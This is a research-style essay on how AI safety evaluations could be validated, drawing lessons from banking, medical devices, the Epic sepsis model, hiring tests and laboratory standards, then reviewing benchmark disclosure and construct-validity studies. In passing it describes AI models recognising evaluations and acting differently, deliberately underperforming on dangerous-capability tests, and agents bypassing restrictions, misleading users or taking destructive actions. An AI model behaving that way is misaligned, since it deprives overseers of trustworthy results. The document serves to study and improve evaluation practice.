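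1. Define the question of interest, here which participants can safely do without monitoring in hospital.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model predicts and whether any other evidence will inform the decision.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. Both are high if the model alone decides who goes home.
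4. Plan how to establish credibility, covering the training data, separate test data and measures of performance.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

If the model is inadequate, the company can add other evidence to reduce its reliance on the model, test the model more rigorously, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or give up the proposed use. A company that relies less on a model therefore needs less evidence about it. Similarly, a biology test that can clear an AI model for release by itself needs stronger supporting evidence than the same test used alongside trials with people and a review of the safeguards.

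The manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI may want to retrain the software after the FDA has authorised it. Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and the risks and benefits. For example, a manufacturer whose software finds bleeding on brain scans might expect to retrain it for a new scanner. The plan would specify the test data and the minimum accuracy. If the retrained version reaches that accuracy, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Otherwise, the manufacturer keeps the old version and records the failure. Significant changes outside the plan generally need a new review.

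### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model in 2018 to warn doctors about sepsis. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

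In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers found 0.63. They also found that the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct, figures repeated in a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

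Epic disputed the study at the time, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides had measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by relying on the doctor's suspicion. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

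Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including 7,401 with sepsis. The area under the curve, which measures only how well the model separates patients with sepsis from those without, was between 0.82 and 0.92. That was close to the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported and better than the old version at every site.

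But performance varied from one health system to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to send an alert at a score of 14, whereas Emory Healthcare could wait until 37. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have missed more cases. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. They also found no major differences in results by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the underlying rate of sepsis.

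The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises that the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a cutoff that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. The study reported the exclusion openly and followed the developer's advice, but a reader who saw only the 60% would overestimate how many patients the model protects. An AI developer who drops refused or crashed attempts from a safety evaluation can create the same misunderstanding.

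The new study also has weaknesses. Doctors were already seeing the new alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. It did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, and it was published about four years after the new version was released. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the faulty old version, so releasing the new one had not fully fixed the problem.

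### Hiring tests and the four-fifths rule

American employers have had federal instructions for validating hiring tests since 1978, when four agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Under the Guidelines, if a test produces markedly worse results for one race, sex or ethnic group, the employer must show that the test is related to the job, change it, or drop it.

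The usual check for such a difference is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose 60 of 100 men (60%) and 21 of 50 women (42%) pass an aptitude test. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70, which counts as evidence of adverse impact. If three more women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, which meets the rule. Because so few results can change the outcome, the Guidelines make allowances for small samples. They also allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant.

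A ratio of success rates is a poor measure when failures are rare but dangerous. If an AI model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 96% in Swahili, the ratio is 0.97, well above the four-fifths threshold used in hiring. Yet the model complies with harmful requests four times as often in Swahili. Safety evaluators who borrow the four-fifths rule would have to compare failure rates instead.

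The validity study can use criterion evidence, content evidence, or evidence that the test measures a construct the job requires. Employers have to determine whether a criterion study is technically feasible before choosing one, since a small firm may hire too few people to learn anything from their later performance. The Guidelines also do not accept a test's reputation, its publisher's promotional material or the number of other employers using it in place of evidence of validity. Under that rule, the use of Epic's first model by hundreds of hospitals would not have counted as evidence that it was valid.

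Employers must check at least once a year for adverse impact on each group that makes up 2% or more of the relevant workforce, according to an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2000). If the selection process as a whole has an adverse impact, they must keep records of which parts caused it. Federal agencies have enforced the rules, and rejected applicants can sue.

The federal government is close to withdrawing the Guidelines. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. In July, the federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules. In October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a final rule rescinding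 the parts of the Guidelines on adverse impact and validation, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The EEOC had apparently not published the rule by early December, so its version of the Guidelines still applies to private employers.

After rescission, Title VII would still require employers to justify tests that have a disparate impact, and applicants and states could still bring claims. Employers would lose the official explanation of how to meet that duty, although courts may continue to find it persuasive. Local rules would also remain, including New York City's law on audits of automated hiring tools.

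The legal opinion would also shift the burden of proof. According to the National Law Review, it presumes that common selection procedures are related to the job and leaves the person suing to prove causation and identify an equally effective alternative with less impact. A similar presumption for AI safety evaluations would let developers rely on a test until an outsider proved it defective, and outsiders rarely have the access to do that. Data may also become scarcer in hiring. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) describes a plan to end the annual reports that show large employers' workforces by race and sex.

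### Fitness for purpose in the laboratory

Laboratories that test water, food or steel often follow ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard last revised in 2017. A laboratory that uses an established method as written has to verify that it can achieve the expected performance. If it invents a method, modifies one or uses one outside its intended scope, it has to validate the method for the new use. For example, a procedure for measuring lead in tap water may fail in seawater because the salt interferes.

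A laboratory can validate a method for measuring lead by testing samples with a known lead content, varying the conditions slightly, and comparing its results with those of another method or laboratory. It records the requirements, the procedure, the results and a statement that the method is fit for its intended use. Accreditation bodies send assessors to check the work and can suspend or withdraw the laboratory's accreditation.

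When a laboratory reports that a sample meets a legal limit, it also has to document a decision rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty. Suppose the limit for lead is 10 micrograms per litre and a sample measures 9.5, plus or minus 1. A simple rule would pass it, while a cautious rule would pass only samples at 9 or below. The cautious rule would clear a model at the imaginary biology gate, which has a cutoff of 60% and a margin of error of seven points, only if the model scored under 53%.

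A laboratory that discovers a fault has to assess how serious it is, including its effect on earlier results. It may have to stop work, notify customers and recall reports, and an authorized person decides when testing can resume.

### Where the comparison breaks down

All four fields can check their tests against known outcomes or reference samples. Borrowers default or repay, patients develop sepsis or don't, and a laboratory can buy a sample with a certified lead content. Nobody has a comparable set of AI-assisted biological attacks for checking AI safety evaluations. A developer can still count common failures, such as harmful requests that get past a filter, but success in stopping those may be little evidence that the safeguards would stop a rare and skilled attacker.

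The lack of outcomes is a good reason to change the kind of evidence required, but not to drop the requirement. The Uniform Guidelines allow an employer that cannot run a study against job performance to use the other two forms of evidence. An AI developer without outcomes faces a harder version of this problem, since it often cannot observe the "job" either.

AI models also change faster than the products these rules were designed for. Wong and colleagues collected data between August 2023 and March 2025 and published in February 2026, while OpenAI settled Astra's cyber classification in less than four weeks. Change control plans solve only part of this problem. They suit changes that a developer can describe beforehand, such as a new filter or a longer conversation limit, but a new generation of models may gain abilities that nobody listed.

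An AI model may also recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour. Banking and hiring have some experience of similar behaviour, because fraudsters adapt to detection models and applicants practise for aptitude tests. Unlike them, the AI model is itself the product whose release depends on the result.

Banks also have a financial incentive to find bad models. The Federal Reserve defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and a bank that misjudges its borrowers loses its own money. An AI developer has less of its own at stake, so internal challenge is likely to be weaker than at a bank unless reviewers can delay a release or report to someone outside the company.

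The validation regimes in banking, medicine and hiring don't prove that validation prevents disasters. Guidance documents describe what regulators expect, and the Epic study covers only one sepsis model. The study does show that a developer's own figures can be honestly calculated and still mislead the people who rely on them, even when there is plenty of outcome data.

### Requirements that still apply

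Several of the requirements need neither a long record of outcomes nor a stable product. Applied to safety evaluations, they would give developers the following duties:

| Requirement | Where it comes from | What an AI developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use first | Drug regulation | Name the model version, the release decision and the other evidence before testing |
| Match the evidence to the risk | Banking and drug regulation | Provide the strongest support for tests that can clear a model by themselves |
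| Give critics real power | Banking | Record objections and replies, and let reviewers delay a release |
| Validate again in new settings | Hospitals and laboratories | Repeat the test when the languages, tools or users differ |
| Report exclusions | The sepsis studies | Count refused, failed and discarded attempts, and show how they affect the score |
| Ignore reputation | Hiring | Support the claim with evidence, however popular the benchmark is |
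| Limit unvalidated uses | Banking | Restrict access and warn users while validation is incomplete |
| Plan for changes | Medical devices | List the changes that require a retest and the result each must achieve |
| Trace the effects of a fault | Laboratories | Find every earlier release that relied on the faulty test and inform those affected |

Most of these duties cost little compared with training a frontier model. Tracing the effects of a fault could be more disruptive, because a developer that finds an error in its grader might have to reconsider whether models that millions of people already use are safe to release. It could do so only if it had kept the original answers, the grader's instructions and the exact version of each model.

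## Document reviews: what is published about the validity of safety tests

Outsiders can judge a safety test only from what its creators publish. Researchers have reviewed hundreds of papers that introduce AI tests, along with developers' safety policies and model reports, and counted how often they include evidence that a test is valid. A test without published evidence may still be valid, since a careful team may have checked its grader and not published the checks. But people outside that team have little reason to rely on the result until they have seen those checks.

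### What benchmark authors disclose

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of construct validity in 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them down with keywords and an AI model. 29 experts then reviewed the remaining papers using the same set of questions.

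Most papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, although nearly half of those definitions covered contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other papers could not easily tell whether a small lead was due to chance. In 12.3% of the papers, the authors relied entirely on convenience samples (questions that were already available), and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it will handle larger numbers. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity.

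Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. They want benchmark authors to define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test questions leaking into training data, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim of construct validity. Measuring only the phenomenon is hard. About a fifth of the benchmarks, for example, required answers in a structured format, which some models have trouble producing. A biology test could therefore wrongly pass a model as safe when it can explain how to grow a virus but gets the format wrong.

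These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the benchmarks were also unrelated to release decisions.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 170 of them (81%) covered only predefined, known risks, for example by trying a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that researchers already expected. Five covered problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as failure on unfamiliar data, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

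In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Another 36 had severity levels, and 14 of those had a principled reason for the levels. In the other 22, the levels came from the researchers' own judgement or an AI model's labels, or had no stated reason. Yu and colleagues warn that their counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements.

A fixed list of known jailbreaks is a reasonable test if the developer claims only that the model resists those jailbreaks, but it is misleading when someone reads the result as evidence of general safety. The most worrying figure may therefore be that only 72 papers (34%) specified which risks their benchmark left out. Nearly all of the papers (94%) acknowledged some uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer that a release committee can't use to estimate how far the true result might be from the published one.

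### From a refusal rate to expected harm

A refusal rate shows how often a model turns down the harmful requests in a test. It doesn't show how often real users make such requests or how much damage an answer would do. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction for the first problem:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into a given category. The formula was tried on Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of the benchmark's self-harm requests and answered the other 2.2%. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of all requests in WildChat. Multiplying 0.022 by 0.0005 gives 0.000011, or about 11 answered self-harm requests per million requests of all kinds.

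| Category | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Answered per million, recalculated | Answered per million, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | about 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | about 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 | about 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 | about 1,200 |

The last two published results do not follow from the published inputs. They would be correct if the two prevalence figures were swapped, so either those figures or the results are in the wrong rows. A developer using the published results would work on violence first, but sexual content looks worst when the results are recalculated.

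Yu and colleagues' main point still holds after the correction. All four refusal rates are above 80%, yet the recalculated frequency for sexual content is about 800 times that for self-harm.

The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark requests. It also treats each request as a single attempt. If a model has an independent 1% chance of complying each time, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

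A developer has to estimate the severity of a harm as well as its frequency, because even a low frequency can be too high if the harm is severe enough. Suppose one request in 100 million asks for serious help with a biological weapon, and the model complies with 1% of those. A service that handles a billion requests a day would give such an answer about once every ten days, and that answer could do more harm than thousands of offensive jokes.

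Yu and colleagues try this for copyright, where lawsuits provide some data on costs. They multiply five estimates for a medium-sized service running GPT-4 Turbo:

- a 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests in a jailbreak test
- a 1% share of requests that resemble jailbreaks
- a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to litigation
- 3.6 million requests a year
- average damages of $31,591

The product is about $14,000 a year, presented only as an order of magnitude. A similar estimate isn't possible for biological weapons because data on attacks is lacking.

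Two models with the same test score could pose very different risks after release if one reaches many more users. Yu and colleagues also tested models on mental-health conversations with simulated American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT reached 59% of the relevant teenagers and Claude only 3%. The estimate depends on these usage assumptions and on an AI grader that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 answers.

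### What developers leave out

Benchmark authors usually don't decide whether to release a model, so developers' own documents are better evidence about release gates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

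A company could raise its score to 54% by adopting the best practice of each of its peers. For risk analysis, even the best practices combined reached only 39%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so a reader could not tell which test result would stop a release.

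Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies. Some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a log of the changes or a reason for them, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the changes were justified.

A model report should explain the tests of one model, which a policy describes only in general terms. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biology and cybersecurity. The models often scored well on the dangerous-capability tests, so the missing explanation matters more. The essay also criticises the companies for weak elicitation and for sharing too little for outsiders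 to tell how much ability the testers had missed.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, also describes evaluations with so little information available that outsiders cannot know exactly what they measure. The reviewers found no strong evidence in the existing tests that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in introducing stronger protections anyway.

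Some older reports also left out either the results with safeguards or the results without them, though both are needed to judge how well safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* credits OpenAI with reporting how its model o1 performed before and after it added safeguards. Anthropic had reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining the term or reporting results with the safeguards on. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave only results with safeguards. Readers could get some idea of what Claude was able to do and what Gemini's users would encounter, but they couldn't work out how much the safeguards had helped in either model.

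Missing baselines cause a similar problem. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* reports an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. She said Anthropic had claimed strong security capabilities for a model it was withholding from the public, but had not compared it with existing automated tools or given a false-positive rate. A tool that reports 100 security flaws is much less impressive if 90 of them do not exist.

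*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers typically leave out when they make safety claims. When they claim, for example, that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, they typically don't publish the prompts, the instructions to the graders or the reason for the threshold. When they claim that outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons, they almost never publish the test protocol or explain the threshold. The paper doesn't count how many reports have each gap, so its list is weaker evidence than a systematic review. It also cites a 2025 transparency index in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100 and none adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data.

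### The newest system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Recent cards contain a lot of information, but it is often still unclear how the test results relate to the decision to release the model.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model than Opus 5.5, describes an exercise in which teams used it on difficult scientific tasks. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of 16 participants working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

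Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Thezvi agrees with the decision but asks how much higher the numbers would have had to be to change it, for example whether 30 working days or a feasibility score of 6 would have been enough. Participants' opinions and graders' estimates are also weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that worked without the model.

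According to OpenAI's post *How we measure alignment*, the GPT-6.2 system cards describe tests of whether agents bypass restrictions, mislead users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may recognise a test and act differently in it. The company bases release decisions on a wider body of evidence, including observations from training and internal use, and attempts by AI agents to provoke bad behaviour. Using more kinds of evidence is sensible, but it makes the decisions harder for outsiders to check. The post does not explain how OpenAI weighs conflicting evidence.

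Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, comes closer to a written validity argument. It divides the argument about misaligned AI into eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company's analysis of threats is sufficient. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also acknowledges that models could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities.

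Writing out an argument this way helps critics find the step they disagree with. For example, Redwood Research has challenged the claim, in assessments by Anthropic and METR, that the assessment is reliable enough to have found hidden problems. It argues that neither capability evaluations nor auditing games, in which investigators search a model for a planted flaw, strongly support that claim. Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that its earlier model Mythos Preview had no unknown dangerous tendencies.

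Corrections are also useful evidence. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 86.81% to 86.57%. It had found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways, and when it reran them without the leaked answers, the model still got eight right. The change is tiny, but readers can learn from the note what went wrong and how Anthropic fixed it. Ranking developers by the number of errors they admit would put a company that publishes such notes below one that never looks for mistakes.

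### What the proposed standards ask for

Several groups have proposed rules for what an evaluation report should contain. STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is meant to let readers see what each evaluation tests, how the developer ran it and how the results informed decisions. AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deals with automated benchmark tests more generally. It covers choosing a benchmark for a stated objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

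Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require such disclosure for publication. Authors would list every claim that a powerful model is safe enough, name the evidence needed to check it, and report the uncertainty in every number. They would also write a scope statement describing the model version, the test environment, and the elicitation and scoring methods.

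In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a company claims that its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about weapons of mass destruction. According to the scope statement, the testers removed the model's safeguards but used only simple prompts, with no supporting software. They did not estimate the AI grader's error rate or control for evaluation awareness. The large number of prompts offers little reassurance, because a moderately competent attacker might elicit much more from the model than the testers did.

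NeurIPS could ask for revisions, require weaker claims or reject a paper. But the rules would cover only papers that developers choose to submit, and a company can release a model without publishing a conference paper about it.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on November 13, 2026, makes recommendations for designing, running and reporting tests. There is no penalty for not following them. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company thinks developers should start by defining what they want to measure, checking AI graders against human judgement and reporting uncertainty.

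Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's more detailed advice, which is to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers, since a model that refuses to talk about suicide doesn't help people who need it. Anthropic also prefers simulated conversations to single questions, and fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point. This is much stricter than testing single answers, because a model with an independent 1% chance of failing on each turn would fail nearly 10% of ten-turn conversations.

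Anthropic's November post defines a safety evaluation more narrowly than most release policies do, as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not of its specific capabilities. Much of the post's advice would also improve capability tests, but it does not determine what result should count as crossing a threshold such as CB-2.

A separate guide, Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for simple questions. These minimums are reasonable for common failures but too small to rule out a rare failure with catastrophic results. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that passes all 100 conversations could still have a true failure rate of almost 3%, and one that passes all 1,000 questions could have a rate of about 0.3%.

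### A validation file

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that readers of any safety evaluation ask what the evaluators measured and which claims that supports. A validation file should contain enough to answer both questions. The table combines the proposed standards with the gaps that reviewers found.

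| Item in the file | Doubt it answers | Who asks for it or points out its absence |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, the model version and its configuration | Does the result apply to the model that users will get? | Vishwarupe and colleagues; Yu and colleagues |
| A definition of what the test measures | Do the testers, graders and readers mean the same thing? | Bean and colleagues; Anthropic; NIST |
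| The origin and selection of the test items | Do the tasks represent the real danger? | Bean and colleagues |
| A check for leaked test items | Had the model already seen the questions? | Bean and colleagues; Anthropic |
| A record of elicitation | Could a better effort have brought out more ability? | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Results with and without safeguards | Is the model unable to help, or only unwilling? | *Mind the Mitigation Gap* |
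| The grading rules and the grader's agreement with experts | Did the grader mark the answers correctly? | Anthropic; Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Sample sizes, repeated runs and margins of error | Could the result be luck? | Bean and colleagues; Yu and colleagues; Anthropic |
| Rates of harmful answers and needless refusals | Did the model pass by refusing everything? | Anthropic |
| Estimates of severity and frequency in use | How much harm could the remaining failures do? | Yu and colleagues |
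| The threshold and the reasons for it | What result would have changed the decision? | Stelling and colleagues; thezvi; STREAM |
| Known gaps, including evaluation awareness | What might the test have missed? | Yu and colleagues; Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| A list of redactions, with reasons | Is the developer hiding a hazard or a weakness? | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| A log of corrections and policy changes | Has the evidence or the standard changed since? | Stelling and colleagues |

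*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies and examines the public evidence on ten models. It recommends reporting capability, robustness and disclosure separately. A developer should not reduce the file to a single grade, because excellent statistics cannot make up for poor elicitation.

When a release depends on a low capability score, I would look first at the elicitation record and the threshold. Both are often missing, and without them a reader cannot tell whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit the capability or whether any plausible score would have stopped the release.

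### Keeping test items secret

A developer has good reasons not to publish the whole file. Questions about making a pathogen more dangerous could help someone do it, and details of a filter could help people get past it. Published questions can also leak into training data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason, which is that some information is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company uses.

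One answer is to give some readers more access than others. Anthropic already does this with its safety roadmap. It publishes a redacted version and gives the full one to its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has also started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a claim should depend on who can examine the evidence for it. If the evidence is safe to publish, authors publish it and can make their claim in full. If it is hazardous, a confidential panel examines it and states publicly whether it is adequate, which supports a strong but qualified claim. If even confidential review is impossible, authors may mention the result as background but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

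This last rule is the most important part of the proposal, because without it, keeping a test secret would have no drawback. But it may be too strict for some government work, where a classified test could be the best evidence available. The proposed panel would have five to seven members and take at most five papers per conference cycle during its trial, far too few to review every important release. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, and many have worked with the companies they would have to judge.

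Developers can disclose a good deal without a panel. They could publish the number of questions on each topic, the question writers' qualifications, the grader's error rate and a few harmless examples. Before testing, they could also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor with access to the file could later confirm that the developer had not replaced the difficult questions after seeing the results. Developers could also safely publish how many hours testers spent on elicitation, because that would not help anyone build a weapon.

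## Statistical studies and experiments: whether the tests measure what they name

A developer can publish every document reviewers ask for and still rely on a test that measures the wrong thing. Researchers can check for this by giving many models the same set of tests and comparing the results, or by changing one part of a test and measuring how much the score changes. Neither approach needs data on real attacks, so developers can use both before a release.

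### Comparing tests with one another

If two tests both measure refusal, they should rank models in roughly the same order (convergent evidence), and their rankings should agree less with the ranking from an algebra test than with each other (discriminant evidence). Researchers often measure this agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

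Two tests can also agree because they have the same design. If both use multiple-choice questions, models that are good at multiple choice will do well on both. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for this by measuring several traits with several methods. Two tests of the same trait that use different methods should agree, and they should agree more than two tests of different traits that use the same method. If they don't, the scores may depend more on the method than on the trait.

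In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to public AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. They dropped four on which the best model scored little better than the median model, and four more on which answer formatting seemed to determine the ranking, leaving 48.

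Benchmarks of the same capability mostly ranked the models in a similar order, but benchmarks of the same safety property often didn't. Correlations among refusal tests, among bias tests and among tests of "safety detection" (recognising unsafe text) varied widely and were frequently near zero or negative. Where they were negative, models that looked safer on one test tended to look less safe on another with the same label. A developer that publishes a single refusal score may therefore rank well because of the benchmark it chose.

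Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in the answers to individual questions. They fitted one statistical model that gave each AI model a single ability across a pair of benchmarks and another that gave it a separate ability on each, then compared how well the two predicted held-out answers. Separate abilities improved the area under the curve by an average of 0.012 for pairs labelled with the same capability and 0.032 for pairs labelled with the same safety property. Both gains are small, but the larger one suggests that safety tests with the same label have less in common than capability tests do.

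Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations as proof that any test is bad, because a safety concept may have several parts. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate. Similarly, a model could refuse most harmful requests about weapons but answer many involving harassment, and two sound tests of refusal would then rank it differently. The labels were also broad, because benchmark creators often describe their concepts vaguely.

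This caveat helps justify the benchmarks more than the release decisions that rely on them. If refusal has many aspects, a developer can't establish it by testing only one. The developer has to specify which kinds of request its claim covers and test each of them.

### Format, reasoning and general ability

Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests would correlate, based on whether the two shared a scoring format and whether they shared a concept. Sharing a format had a weight of 0.275 in that prediction, and sharing a concept had a weight of 0.138. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a fixed answer exactly, and free answers scored by an AI grader. One multiple-choice test of refusal behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like the free-answer tests of refusal.

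When format meant only whether the test had an AI grader, its weight rose to 0.526 and the positive effect of a shared concept disappeared. The second result calls for caution because nearly all the benchmarks with AI graders in the collection tested refusal or over-refusal, which makes the grader's effect hard to distinguish from the topic's. An experiment that gave the same refusal questions to the same models in several formats would separate the two effects.

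The bias benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison, because several of them cover both race and gender. If they measured gender bias, their gender results should agree. Instead, a benchmark's gender results agreed more with its own race results than with another benchmark's gender results.

Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a popular test of bias. In one question, two people, one of them a man, often go to the gym, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. If a model picks the man, its answer may reflect a stereotype or just poor reasoning. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report this score as their only bias result when they release a commercial model, so some of them may be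 presenting better reasoning as lower bias.

Ren, Basart and colleagues had raised the same problem two years earlier in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined a dozen capability benchmarks into one general score, which captured about 71% of the variation among chat models, and compared it with scores on safety benchmarks. MT-Bench, then a common test of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 among the capability benchmarks themselves. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

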